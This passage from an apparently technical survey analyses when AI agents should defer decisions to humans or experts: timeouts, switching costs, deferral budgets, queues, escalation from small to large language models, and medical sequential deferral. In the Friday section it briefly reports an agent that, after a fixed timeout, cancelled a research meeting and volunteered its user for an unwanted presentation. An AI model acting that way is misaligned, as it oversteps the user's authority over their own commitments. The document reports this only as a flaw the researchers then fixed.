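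The fee varies by case because some reviews take the expert longer than others. If the agent is right with probability 0.60 and the expert with probability 0.95, deferring saves 3.5 before the fee. That justifies a ten-minute review with a fee of 1 but not a forty-minute review with a fee of 4. An agent that applies one average fee to every case will defer too many of the cases that take long to review. The fee can also depend on how the agent reaches the expert. In Electric Elves, Scerri and colleagues set a higher cost for a message to the user's mobile phone than for a dialog box on the user's workstation.

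### Waiting for an answer

Friday's first version learned from examples when to hand a decision to its user, and then waited indefinitely for a reply. When no reply came, other attendees turned up at the meeting room and wasted their time. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. Performance improved, but one Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give.

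Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers. The strategy H(5)A, for example, gives the human five minutes and then returns the decision to the agent. To compare strategies, the agent needs the quality of each party's decision, the distribution of the human's response time, and the cost of having no decision yet. Write g(t) for the probability density of a reply at time t, G(T) for the chance of a reply by time T, and W(t) for the total cost of waiting until t. The expected cost of H(T)A is then

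∫₀ᵀ g(t)[(1 − q)L + W(t)] dt + [1 − G(T)][(1 − p)L + W(T)].

The integral covers replies that come in time. The last term covers the case where no reply comes in time, so the agent incurs the loss from waiting and still has to rely on its own judgement.

The agent should plan to take back control if the expected cost of further waiting comes to exceed the value of the expert's better decision. Suppose p = 0.80 and q = 0.95, so that a reply is worth 1.5. A user at a workstation took five minutes on average to answer Friday. Assume that the chance of a reply is the same in every minute, however long the agent has waited. If waiting costs a steady 0.2 a minute, the expected wait costs 1 and the agent should ask. After ten minutes of silence the expected further wait is still five minutes, so the agent should keep waiting. At 0.4 a minute the expected wait costs 2, and the agent should not ask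 at all. A time limit does not help in either case, because the expected cost of further waiting and the value of a reply stay the same as time passes.

The cost per minute of delaying a meeting rises as people sit in the room. Suppose it is 0.05t after t minutes. Each further minute of waiting has about a one in five chance of bringing a reply, which makes that minute worth roughly 0.3, so the agent should wait until the cost per minute reaches 0.3, after six minutes. This strategy, H(6)A, asks the user, waits up to six minutes and then acts. It saves about 0.63 on average compared with acting at once, so the agent should ask only if the interruption itself costs less than that. When Friday could reach its user only through a handheld computer, the average reply took an hour. A minute of waiting is then worth 0.025, the best limit is half a minute, and asking saves less than 0.01. A fixed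 five-minute limit would be about right in the first case but pointless when replies are this slow.

Scerri and colleagues' estimates show the same pattern. For a small meeting with the user in the office, they estimated an expected utility of 14.8 for acting alone, 41.9 for asking and then taking control back, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, they estimated 14.6 for both asking first and acting alone.

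Friday could also postpone the meeting to give the user more time to reply. This is most useful when the user is moderately likely to reply, since a prompt user doesn't need the extra time and an unresponsive one won't use it. Each postponement annoys people more than the last. The earlier version had once delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, so the researchers raised the penalty for further delays and ruled out a fourth.

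To see how far these results depended on Friday's circumstances, they generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers, with waiting costs that grew exponentially at different rates, and calculated the best strategy for each group. When waiting costs grew very slowly, most of the best strategies had a single step, giving control to the best decision-maker and leaving it there. When costs grew fast, most had two steps, giving the best decision-maker control briefly and then returning it to the agent. At intermediate rates, the strategies varied much more in length, and many included several handovers and postponements. Overall, about 70% of the best strategies transferred control more than once. Every group included someone who could answer instantly but less well than the others, which favours strategies with a fallback.

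In tests, Friday's planner asked the user in more situations as the penalty for postponing a meeting rose, then in fewer as it rose further. When the penalty was low, a mistaken postponement did little harm, so Friday could decide alone. When it was very high, Friday could safely decide not to postpone. It asked most at intermediate penalties, where the right action was least certain. A penalty on asking reduced the number of questions, as expected.

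W(t) also depends on what happens during the wait. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) argues that when a system is failing, the loss from correcting the fault late depends on the default state of control that persists until the correction. W(t) rises much more slowly for a vehicle that stops while it waits for instructions than for one that keeps driving.

### Switching control back and forth

A driver who takes over from an automatic system has to work out what is happening on the road, and this effort is separate from the labour of driving. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, include it in an MDP in which a switching policy chooses a controller d at each step, given the state and the previous controller d′. The cost of a step is

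c_env(s, a) + c_ctrl(d) + c_switch(d, d′).

The three terms are the cost of the action's effect on the environment, the cost of using the current controller, and the cost of changing controllers. The planner has to keep the previous controller in the state to detect a switch.

Suppose a mistake costs 10, and the expert charges 1 per step and is right with probability 0.98. A step under the expert then has an expected cost of 1.2. If switching is free, the agent should defer when p, its own probability of being right, is below 0.88. Now suppose each switch costs 0.5. If the agent has control before and after a step, deferring that step takes two switches and costs 2.2, so the agent should defer only if p is below 0.78. If the expert has control before and after, acting takes two switches, so the agent should act only if p is above 0.98. An agent that is right with probability 0.96 on an easy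 step should therefore leave the step to the expert if it falls between two hard ones. If there are two such easy steps in a row, acting on both saves 1.6 and the switches cost 1, so the agent should take control back.

The MDP has two layers because the choice of controller and the environment's response are separate events. In the first layer, the switching policy picks a controller, whose own policy determines the action. In the second, the environment moves to a new state. A learning system can therefore use every observed action to learn about the environment, whichever controller took it, while learning each controller's behavior separately. This helps most when many teams work in similar environments. For a single team with more actions than controllers, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues obtain a weaker guarantee than a standard learning algorithm has.

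Their method keeps rectangular sets of candidate models for the controllers and the environment, and plans backwards as in a robust MDP. But it plans with the most favourable model in each set, because this optimism leads it to try controllers whose behaviour is still uncertain. A robust agent could use the same recursion with the least favourable models. Both versions would assume that a controller behaves the same way just after a switch as at any other time. In *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, the later version of the paper, Balazadeh, De and colleagues add that a practical system may also need to model the difference in reaction times between people and machines.

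### Charging for acting instead

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) penalizes acting instead of deferring. The agent incurs a penalty η for each decision it makes itself and none when it defers to a default policy. The lazy-gap is the value of the agent's best action minus the expected value if the default policy picks the next action, and the agent takes control only where this gap exceeds η. For a single decision, the agent acts when p > q + η/L. With q = 0.95 and η = 0.2, it must be right with probability above 0.97 to act. If η is at least as large as the biggest gap under the default policy, the agent never acts.

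In a task with a fixed number of steps, a penalty on actions is interchangeable with a penalty on deferrals. Subtracting η for every action is the same as subtracting η for every step and adding it back for each deferral, so the action penalty works like a deferral penalty of −η. The two differ if the agent can affect how long the task lasts, because an agent penalized for each action gains by finishing early.

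Penalizing an agent for acting makes sense when the other party would be doing the work anyway. Jacq and colleagues mention a self-driving car that lets the human drive except in critical situations. The person is already driving, so the car's intervention is the disruption. But they mainly wanted to make the agent's behaviour easier to interpret, since the penalty makes it possible to see in which states its decisions matter. On Atari games, agents with a weak default policy, even a random one, often performed nearly as well as a standard learning agent, and sometimes better, while taking control in only some states.

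*Timing Is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) presents LICRA, a method for problems in which doing nothing is free and every action has a strictly positive cost, such as a transaction fee or fuel. One learned policy proposes an action and another decides whether to take it. The agent acts when the value after the action, minus its cost, is higher than the value of doing nothing. If a person or an existing controller carries on whenever the agent does nothing, then doing nothing amounts to deferral, and LICRA's comparison is the same as the lazy agent's.

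### A queue of cases

So far the cost of a deferral has depended on the case and the expert. When cases share an expert, it also depends on the other cases the agent has deferred. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system that can either accept a language model's answer or send it to a queue for expert review. In each round a question may arrive, with the model's answer and a confidence level. The system incurs a cost of L if it accepts a wrong answer, c if it defers, and a holding cost of h per round for every case in the queue. The experts are always right, the system knows all three costs, and the queue has a maximum length.

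Let Δ(b) be the expected increase in future costs when a case joins a queue of b others. The best policy is to defer when

(1 − p)L > c + Δ(b), that is, when p < 1 − [c + Δ(b)]/L.

This is the threshold for an infallible expert, with the future cost of congestion added to the fee. Saketos and colleagues prove that the added cost never falls as the queue grows, so a longer queue never raises the threshold.

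The experiments use L = 1, c = 0.25 and h = 0.03, a queue of at most eight cases, and a chance μ = 0.35 that the experts finish a case in any round. In the final round, Δ(b) = h(b + 1 − μ)/μ. Accepting an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected cost of 0.40.

| Cases already waiting | Cost of deferring, c + Δ(b) | Deferral threshold | Answer with p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | defer |
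| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | defer |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | accept |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | accept |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.09 | accept |
| 8 | queue full | none | accept |

With seven cases waiting, the system should accept even an answer that is probably wrong. In the final round, the congestion cost of deferring a case is only that case's own wait. In earlier rounds, a deferred case also delays cases that the system will defer later, and the threshold never exceeds the 0.69 in the first row. A system that counted only each case's own wait would therefore defer too often.

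The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first, and the system can estimate it only from deferred cases that an expert has reviewed. If the system relied on the average so far, a few answers that were correct by chance could lead it to accept every later answer at that level, and no further reviews would correct the average. The proposed algorithm instead uses a lower confidence bound on the accuracy, much as the worst-case agent used p_low. The bound makes the system defer more while it has few reviews, and those deferrals produce more reviews.

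Saketos and colleagues measure performance by regret, the extra loss over a policy that knows the accuracies from the start. With K confidence levels and n rounds, regret grows in proportion to K log n if each accuracy either equals a threshold or is not too close to one. Otherwise, it grows at most roughly as √(Kn). They prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

The tests used two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical questions, with two small Qwen models and 100,000 rounds per run. Confidence was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed with the chosen one. A variant of the algorithm with a less cautious bound had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and question set. On the mathematics problems, a simpler system that treated the agreement score as the true accuracy did about as well as the main algorithm. On the medical questions, it had 20 to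 65 times the regret of the less cautious variant, because agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy there. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when experts were slow, but remained competitive when experts answered immediately.

These simulations use real model answers and assume that the expert never errs and that the average review time is the same for every case. Saketos and colleagues note that questions on which the model has low confidence may also be harder to review. If so, the cases that most need an expert would also cause the most congestion.

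### Budgets and shadow prices

Sometimes an organisation limits how often an agent may defer instead of charging a fee for each deferral. Suppose four situations are equally frequent, deferring in them gains 6, 4, 3 and 1 after any existing fee, and the agent may defer half of its cases. It should defer in the first two situations, where the gains are largest. An extra fee of λ per deferral leads to the same choice if λ is between 3 and 4, because the agent then defers only where the gain exceeds λ.

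To derive this for any number of situations, let situation i have frequency fᵢ and gain gᵢ, let dᵢ be the share of its cases that the agent defers, and let B be the budget. The agent maximises Σ fᵢgᵢdᵢ subject to Σ fᵢdᵢ ≤ B. Attaching a multiplier λ to the limit gives

Σ fᵢ(gᵢ − λ)dᵢ + λB.

Each situation now has its own term, so the agent can decide each one separately, deferring if gᵢ > λ. The multiplier λ is called a shadow price because nobody pays it. It equals the gain per deferral from a slightly larger budget. At B = 0.5 the price can be anywhere from 3 to 4, because a little more budget would gain 3 per deferral and a little less would lose 4. At B = 0.6 the price is exactly 3, and the agent defers in the first two situations and in 40% of cases in the third. With a real fee c as well, the threshold for a single decision becomes q − (c + λ)/L.

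The same method can coordinate many agents that share one expert. *Q-Learning Lagrange Policies for Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2021) studies a planner that controls many MDPs under a common budget. Because only the budget links the MDPs, the planner can replace it with a shared multiplier that penalises budget use, then solve each MDP separately for a given multiplier. As the multiplier rises, the best policies favour the actions that yield the most value for the budget they use.

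A fixed threshold for deferring keeps to the budget only on average. Under a strict cap, the threshold has to depend on how many deferrals and cases remain. With the same four possible gains as before and one deferral left, the agent should compare the current gain with the value of saving the deferral. If one more case will follow, that value is the average gain, 3.5, so the agent should defer now for a gain of 6 or 4. If two more cases will follow, the value is 4.25, so the agent should defer now only for a gain of 6. On the last case, saving the deferral is worth nothing, so the agent should defer for any positive gain. Mguni and colleagues extend LICRA to strict limits of this kind, including a maximum number of actions.

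Training can also need a query budget, since standard methods for learning to defer ask every expert about every training example. DeSalvo and colleagues query at most one expert per example, and query more often where the remaining candidate deferral rules disagree. They matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries. Their limit on training queries does not restrict how often the finished system defers.

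An agent can use a shadow price to choose the most valuable deferrals its budget allows, but the budget may still be too small if the agent must ask at a certain rate to avoid irreversible mistakes.

### When the expert's delay is unknown

A fixed fee stands outside the minimum in the robust Bellman equation because it is the same in every model. If the agent does not know how long the expert will take, the cost of waiting varies between models and belongs inside. Suppose the agent has asked and has waited t minutes. Let w(t) be the cost of the next minute and r the chance of a reply in that minute, which the agent knows only to lie between r_low and r_high. Its robust value is

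V(t) = max{ −(1 − p)L, −w(t) + min over r of [−r(1 − q)L + (1 − r)V(t + 1)] }.

The first option is to take control back, and the second is to wait another minute. As long as the expert's answer is better than the agent's own, getting it now is worth more than waiting longer, so the minimum is always at the lowest response rate, r_low. A rectangular set, which lets the response rate change every minute, therefore makes the agent no more cautious here than a set that keeps the rate constant.

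In the meeting example, suppose the agent knows only that the average reply takes between 5 and 60 minutes. Compared with acting at once, waiting up to six minutes saves 0.63 if the user is quick but loses about 0.70 if the user is slow. The robust agent plans for the slow user and waits at most half a minute. If the user might never reply, waiting without a limit could incur the maximum possible loss from delay, whereas a six-minute limit caps the loss from waiting at 0.9.

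Uncertainty about the speed of a queue has a similar effect. In the final round of the queue model, with one case waiting, deferral cost 0.39, so the answer with a 60% chance of being right was worth deferring. If the agent knows only that μ is between 0.20 and 0.50, the cost could be as high as 0.52, so a robust agent accepts the answer. Saketos and colleagues also allow for an unknown service speed, but estimate it instead of assuming the worst, and keep the same worst-case growth of regret. The system can observe the experts' capacity in every round, whatever it decides, but it learns about the model's accuracy only from deferred cases.

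## Should the agent defer now or wait for more evidence?

In the meeting example, Friday had already asked its user and was waiting for a reply. An agent can also wait before it asks. For example, a language model halfway through writing a program may be uncertain whether the program will work. Writing the next few lines often makes this clearer, and the model can still escalate if they go badly. Deferral is therefore a stopping problem. At each step, the agent either hands over the task and stops working on it, or takes one more step and can still hand over later.

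The preprint *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyzes whether a small language model should pass its task to a larger one now or wait for more evidence. A case with one extra step is enough to show the main idea.

### What one more check is worth

Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.80 that its answer is right. A mistake costs 10. An expert charges 1 and is right with probability 0.95. The expected cost is 1.50 for escalating and 2.00 for acting at once, so an agent with only these two options should escalate. Now suppose the agent can first run a check that costs 0.05 and gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

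The check passes with probability 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68. By Bayes' rule the agent's belief then rises to about 0.94, and acting costs 0.59. The check fails with probability 0.32. The belief then drops to 0.50, and the agent escalates for 1.50 because acting would cost 5. The expected cost of waiting is

0.05 + 0.68 × 0.59 + 0.32 × 1.50 = 0.93.

The agent should therefore run the check, even though escalating is better than acting at its present belief. The check does not make it more confident on average, since 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 is again 0.80. This makes the agent's confidence a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A share price can be a martingale too, as Shaikh notes, and an option on the share still has value. The check is useful because its result changes what the agent does. If the agent escalated whatever the result, its expected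 loss would be 1.55, and if it acted whatever the result, 2.05.

Without the check, the agent should escalate whenever its belief is below q − c/L = 0.85. With the check available, it should escalate at once only below about 0.60. Between 0.60 and 0.95 it should run the check, and above 0.95 it should act at once, because the check would prevent too little loss to be worth 0.05. The same pattern appears in Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945, which keeps sampling until the evidence leaves an interval. (An agent with only a range for the check's reliability would also need a worst case for waiting.)

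So far, the agent can wait without anything happening in the meantime. Suppose instead that the delay has a chance r of causing an irreversible loss of 10, which ends the task. Waiting then costs

0.05 + 10r + 0.88(1 − r),

where 0.88 is the expected cost after the check if no such loss occurs. This exceeds 1.50 when r is above 6.25%, so at any higher risk the agent should escalate at once. At a risk of 5% it should still wait, although it then suffers an irreversible loss in one case out of twenty. Minimising expected cost gives no guarantee against such losses.

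### The stopping rule over many steps

In Shaikh's model, the small model writes its answer in T steps, which can be single tokens or longer pieces of reasoning. Each step costs κ. At any step, the small model can pass the task to the larger one at a cost of c, along with a text summary of its work so far. If it never does, it must finish and submit the answer itself.

After each step, the agent receives a signal, such as the entropy of its next-token prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. High entropy doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, and a model can be confident and wrong, so the agent has to learn what the signals mean from earlier answers known to be right or wrong. If a signal is twice as common in right answers as in wrong ones, it doubles the odds of success. The result after step t is p_t, the agent's belief that its finished answer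 would be right.

Let V_t(p) be the lowest expected cost from step t onward when the belief is p. (Here V is a cost, so lower is better.) At the last step,

V_T(p) = min{ c + (1 − q)L, (1 − p)L },

and at every earlier step,

V_t(p) = min{ c + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(p_{t+1})] }.

The agent can escalate now, or take another step and do whatever is best after seeing the next signal. A planner solves the equations backwards from the last step, as in an MDP, with the belief as the state. The example with one check is the last two steps of such a problem.

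Shaikh proves that the best policy has a threshold at each step. Compare two agents at the same step with beliefs of 0.70 and 0.80. The more confident agent is more likely to see a good signal next, and any given signal leaves it with the higher belief. It therefore has at least as good a chance of ending up above any given level. At the last step, a higher belief never means a higher expected cost. If this also holds at step t + 1, it must hold for the cost of continuing from step t, because the more confident agent can expect higher beliefs there. The cost of escalating is the same at every belief. So if escalating is better than continuing at one belief, it is also better at every lower belief, which makes the rule a threshold. The threshold varies over time because the number of remaining steps does. (In the queue model of Saketos and colleagues the threshold also varies with time, but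 because of future congestion.)

An agent that compared only escalating now with finishing alone would escalate when

p_t < q − c/L + (T − t)κ/L.

This is the threshold for a single decision plus a term for the cost of the agent's remaining steps. The correct threshold is never higher than this one. An agent that continues can always go on to finish alone, so the expected cost of continuing is at most that of finishing alone. It is lower whenever a bad signal might lead the agent to escalate later. Continuing is then a better alternative to escalating now, so the agent's belief has to be lower before immediate escalation is worthwhile. At the last step the agent has no later chance to escalate, so both thresholds equal q − c/L.

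The thresholds need not rise steadily towards that value. The penalty for the remaining steps raises early thresholds, and the option to escalate later lowers them. In Shaikh's simulation, an answer has 40 steps, with L = 1, c = 0.15 and q = 0.90. When the penalty per step is 0.002, the threshold rises slowly from 0.02 to 0.08 and then jumps to 0.75 at the last step. When the penalty is ten times as large, the threshold stays near 1 for the first 20 steps, falls to about 0.20 near step 37 and rises again. Shaikh retracts an earlier draft's claim that the thresholds always rise.

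The proof assumes that the signals at different steps are independent given whether the answer will be right, and that the expert's accuracy is unrelated to the signals. Real token signals are correlated, so the agent counts some evidence twice. In a simulation with correlated signals, the rule still had a slightly lower total cost (0.158) than a simpler rule that reacts to single signals (0.166).

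How long the agent should wait depends on how informative the signal is. Shaikh proves that the chance that the agent's belief is on the wrong side of a fixed threshold falls at least exponentially with the number of steps. For a signal that is right 80% of the time, the bound shrinks by a fifth each step.

### What the simulation adds

The table compares several policies on 40,000 simulated questions, of which the small model can answer 60% by itself. The last column adds up the losses from wrong answers, steps and escalations.

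| Policy | Accuracy | Cost of steps and escalations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Always escalate | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Compare only with finishing alone | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Finish, then escalate if confidence is low | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Dynamic programme | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

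The rule that ignores later escalation starts with a threshold of 0.828, far above the initial belief of 0.60, so the agent escalates 62% of questions after the first token, before it has learned much. The dynamic programme escalates only 40% in total, but its advantage over a well-tuned constant threshold is tiny. Most of the benefit here comes from tracking the belief and stopping early rather than from varying the threshold.

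Several policies are more accurate than the expert, but Shaikh gives this result no weight. The simulated expert has a 90% chance of being right on every question, however hard, so a policy can beat it by letting the small model answer the questions it is sure of. If the expert also did better on easy questions, this advantage would shrink and might disappear.

An error in the agent's belief can add more loss than a poor choice of threshold. Shaikh proves that, for an agent using the finish-alone threshold, the extra loss from a decision is at most L times the average error in its belief. With L = 10 and an average error of 0.05, it is at most 0.5. The bound does not apply to arbitrary thresholds. In the simulation's last step, for example, escalating has a loss of 0.25. If the agent uses a threshold of 0.50 and its belief is 0.51 when it should be 0.49, it acts at a loss of 0.51, which is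 0.26 more than escalating, even though its belief is off by only 0.02. The extra loss comes from the bad threshold, because the small error only puts the agent on the wrong side of it.

Confident mistakes are the worst case. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing answers the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the agent needed more help.

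### A test on code

Shaikh also tested the idea on real models, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B as the agent and the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the expert. The models wrote solutions to 257 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, and unit tests checked whether each solution was correct. The belief came from a logistic regression on running averages of three signals: token entropy, the log-probability of the chosen token, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. Each prediction was for a problem left out of the regression's fitting.

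An earlier version of the preprint made three predictions before any real model was run. The first was that escalating partway through an answer would beat deciding after the answer was finished. To solve 75% of the problems, the early policy needed 14,841 tokens, about 30% fewer than the 21,273 the late policy needed. The second was that the belief would become more informative as the answer progressed. The probability that a successful answer had a higher belief than a failing one rose from 0.51 near the start, close to chance, to 0.76 at the end. Shaikh counts both predictions as confirmed. The experiment did not test the third, that the advantage over other methods would shrink as calibration got worse.

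With a threshold of 0.5, the agent escalated 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through its answer. It got 74.7% of the final solutions right, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone. It also used slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model would have used alone, because abandoning bad answers saved more tokens than the larger model wrote. However, this total counts tokens from both models equally, although the larger model has more than four times as many parameters. The policy would use more computation than the small model alone.

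The larger model solved 80.9% of all the problems, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the small model got wrong. An agent that set q to 0.81 for every problem would therefore overestimate how much the expert could help with the problems the agent would fail on its own.

The experiment used a constant threshold, so it did not test the dynamic programme or the value of a schedule. It was run once, on one benchmark with one pair of models. It is reasonable evidence that a small model's own signals can reveal a failing answer early, but weak evidence about how much an optimal stopping rule would help.

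### When the agent acts while it waits

Shaikh's agent uses more computation while it waits, but its unfinished answer affects nobody. A medical agent has to keep treating the patient while it waits, so if it delays deferral by even one step, the clinician may take over a worse case.

Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), a method by Joshi and colleagues, addresses whether to defer now or wait by comparing deferring with acting across many sampled models. The agent's policy is fixed because someone else developed it and the hospital may not be allowed to change it.

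Let V_act(s, t) be the value if the agent's policy acts now, and V_defer(s, t) the value if the expert does. Both values assume the same deferral rule from the next step on. In these terms, the rule is to defer when

Pr[ V_act(s, t) < V_defer(s, t) − c ] > τ,

where Pr is the probability over possible models of the environment, given the hospital's records. Since the agent can still defer at the next step, V_act is also the value of delaying deferral by one step, so the rule compares deferring now with waiting.

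SLTD fits a separate distribution over models for each time step, because a patient may respond differently to the same drug later. For discrete states, it starts with a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, and adds the number of times each transition occurs in the records.

It then draws 200 models and starts with a rule that never defers. Beginning at the last step, it calculates both values for every state under every model. It marks the states where deferring is better in a large enough share of the models, then moves back one step and uses the marks it has just set to determine what happens later. It repeats the whole calculation on several resampled versions of the records.

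Working backwards lets the agent defer before the damage is done. If an action looks harmless now but leads to a bad state three steps later, V_act already includes that loss. As published, though, the equations subtract c only for the deferral being considered, not for later ones. If deferring now would avoid several later deferrals, the rule ignores that benefit.

### Splitting the uncertainty

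When SLTD defers, it also tells the clinician where the uncertainty about the final outcome comes from. It uses the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within a model + variance of the expected outcome between models.

The total variance in the outcome is the variance within each model, which is due to chance, plus the variance between models, which is due to model uncertainty. Suppose two models are equally likely, with expected outcomes of 6 and 8, and the outcome has a variance of 24 within each. The expected outcomes each differ from their average by 1, so the variance between models is 1 and the total is 25. Learning which model is right would remove only 4% of the variance.

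Joshi and colleagues suggest that if model uncertainty is high, more data would help and a clinician might consult colleagues, but if chance dominates, only a careful choice of treatment can reduce the risk. In one sample run on synthetic data and one on simulated diabetes, model uncertainty made up only about 1% of the total at the first deferral. The split between model uncertainty and chance describes the risk the clinician is taking over, but judging whether the clinician will do better requires comparing V_act with V_defer.

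### The SLTD experiments

The synthetic task has eight states and lasts 15 steps. State 6 gives a reward of −5 and every other state gives 1. In states 2, 3 and 4, the agent's policy tends to choose the action that makes state 6 more likely. Partway through, the two actions swap effects, but the policy's choices swap too, so it still favors the action that leads toward state 6. Because states 2 to 4 each give a reward of 1, an agent that considers only the immediate reward has no reason to defer until it reaches state 6.

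Joshi and colleagues used a simulator of adolescents with type 1 diabetes. Over 24 hours, the patient gradually turned into a different one, so a policy trained on the original patient became less suitable. The "clinician" was another learned policy. The two HIV studies used records of 32,960 patients from the EuResist database and 25 common drug combinations. In one, the agent could switch from a first-line therapy to the second-line therapy that guidelines recommend when the virus may have become resistant. In the other, it could switch from a first-line therapy for one subtype of the virus to a therapy that clinicians had chosen for patients with another subtype.

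The table gives the average value, with the share of steps deferred in brackets. The values do not include the deferral cost.

| Method | Synthetic | Diabetes | HIV, resistance | HIV, subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLTD | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |
| SLTD with a single sampled model | 8.01 (51%) | 36.68 (30%) | 9.31 (52%) | 6.49 (37%) |
| SLTD assuming an unchanging environment | 5.59 (100%) | 34.33 (100%) | 11.02 (63%) | 4.29 (32%) |
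| SLTD using immediate reward only | 5.58 (100%) | 36.82 (41%) | 9.67 (53%) | 4.59 (34%) |
| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.37 (47%) | −15.16 (1%) | 3.82 (29%) | 4.73 (42%) |
| Madras and colleagues' method | 5.73 (100%) | 35.39 (33%) | 3.33 (40%) | 4.97 (36%) |
| Augmented MDP | 3.04 (51%) | 13.27 (0%) | not run | not run |
| Agent's policy alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Expert alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |

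On the synthetic task, SLTD deferred on roughly half the steps, or about 7.6 of 15, and did better than either the agent's or the expert's policy alone. It could beat the expert because the expert's policy is not the better one in every state. Deferring raised the value by 9.83 over the agent's own policy, so the same pattern of deferrals would be worth a fee of up to about 1.3 each.

Two simplified versions, one that assumed an unchanging environment and one that used only immediate rewards, deferred at every step of the synthetic task, so their scores were close to the expert's. On the diabetes task, immediate rewards were almost enough, probably because a dose affects blood sugar quickly.

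Modelling change over time does not always help this much. An earlier version of the work, *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021), tested SLTD on a synthetic task that became noisier over time but whose better action stayed the same. The SLTD variant that assumed an unchanging environment scored slightly higher than the one that modelled change, 5.94 against 5.85.

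The runs with a single sampled model ignored model uncertainty. This made almost no difference on the synthetic task and little on the diabetes task, where the run also deferred less often. In the HIV studies, the value fell from 14.79 to 9.31 and from 8.75 to 6.49. In the resistance study, the single-model agent deferred more often and still did worse, so it was deferring at the wrong times.

The HIV figures warrant caution because nobody knows the true dynamics. Joshi and colleagues calculated the values in a model fitted to the data, and they acknowledge that errors in that model could bias the comparison. A single model drawn at random may also be a poor one, which would account for part of the gap. SLTD's lead over the expert in the resistance study is within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also tuned c and τ separately for each method, so differences in deferral frequency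 partly reflect different settings. Even so, SLTD roughly matched or beat the expert on all four tasks while deferring on at most about half of the decisions. Joshi and colleagues published the final paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023.

The augmented MDP adds a deferral action to an ordinary MDP and solves it by value iteration, much like the robust model. It scored only 3.04 on the synthetic task, and on the diabetes task it never deferred and did no better than the agent's own policy. But deferral in this baseline was permanent, and the planner had no access to the expert's policy, so the low score does not count against treating deferral as an action. SLTD with a single model, which scored 8.01, is close to an MDP with a deferral action, solved backwards, in which each deferral lasts one step and the planner has access to the expert's policy.

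### Postponing the decision

An agent can also wait without planning to ask an expert. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies "maturing MDPs", in which the agent's information improves from stage to stage while some of its options expire. In this paper, "defer" means postponing a decision, and the model has no expert.

The agent has three possible plans for the options that will still be open at the next stage. It can choose and act now, choose now but act at the next stage, or wait for the new information and then choose. The gain from information is the value of waiting to choose minus the value of choosing now and acting later. The loss from delay is a bound on how much less any one of these options is worth if the agent carries it out later.

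If the gain from waiting is at least as large as the loss, the agent can safely leave all of these options for later. For now it needs to consider only the options about to expire and the choice to move on to the next stage. This is because waiting to choose is worth at least as much as the best immediate choice, plus the gain and minus the loss.

In the earlier example with one check, escalating now costs 1.50, running the check but escalating whatever the result costs 1.55, and running the check and then choosing costs 0.93. The gain from information is therefore 1.55 − 0.93 = 0.62, and the cost of delay is 1.55 − 1.50 = 0.05. If the delay carries a risk r of irreversible loss, the gain shrinks to 0.62(1 − r) and the cost of delay grows to 0.05 + 8.5r. The two are equal at r = 6.25%, the same limit as before.

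The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it uses the largest loss from delay among all the open options. A single option with a large loss from delay can make the condition fail, even if the agent would never choose that option. When the condition fails, Liu and colleagues compare each open option separately with the best option that is about to expire.

One test of the idea used stock ordering. A cheap supplier takes orders only on Monday, while an expensive one also takes them on Thursday, when the demand forecast is better. Both deliver the following Monday. If the expensive supplier charges the same on both days, postponing an order from it adds no cost, so the agent should decide on Monday how much to order from the cheap supplier and leave any order from the expensive one until Thursday. Learning agents with this restriction built in earned 132.5 more per episode (95%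 confidence interval 56.6 to 213.0) than agents that could order from either supplier on Monday.

Liu and colleagues then made waiting costly by adding a surcharge to Thursday orders. Once the surcharge exceeded about 0.54 per unit, waiting was no longer optimal in some situations. But at a surcharge of 1, learning agents that always waited still earned more than unrestricted ones, because having fewer options made the task easier to learn. At high enough surcharges, the unrestricted agents earned more. A more selective rule, which excluded only the Monday orders that could be ruled out, did better than always waiting at a surcharge of 1, and its lead grew as the surcharge rose further.

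An agent that can ask an expert may lose that chance by waiting. Suppose the expert in the example goes off duty before the check finishes. The agent would then have to act whatever the result, so waiting would have an expected loss of 2.05, compared with 1.50 for escalating now, and the agent should escalate. Waiting is better only if the chance that the expert will still be on duty when the check finishes is above about 49%.

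## Does greater model uncertainty always call for more deferral?

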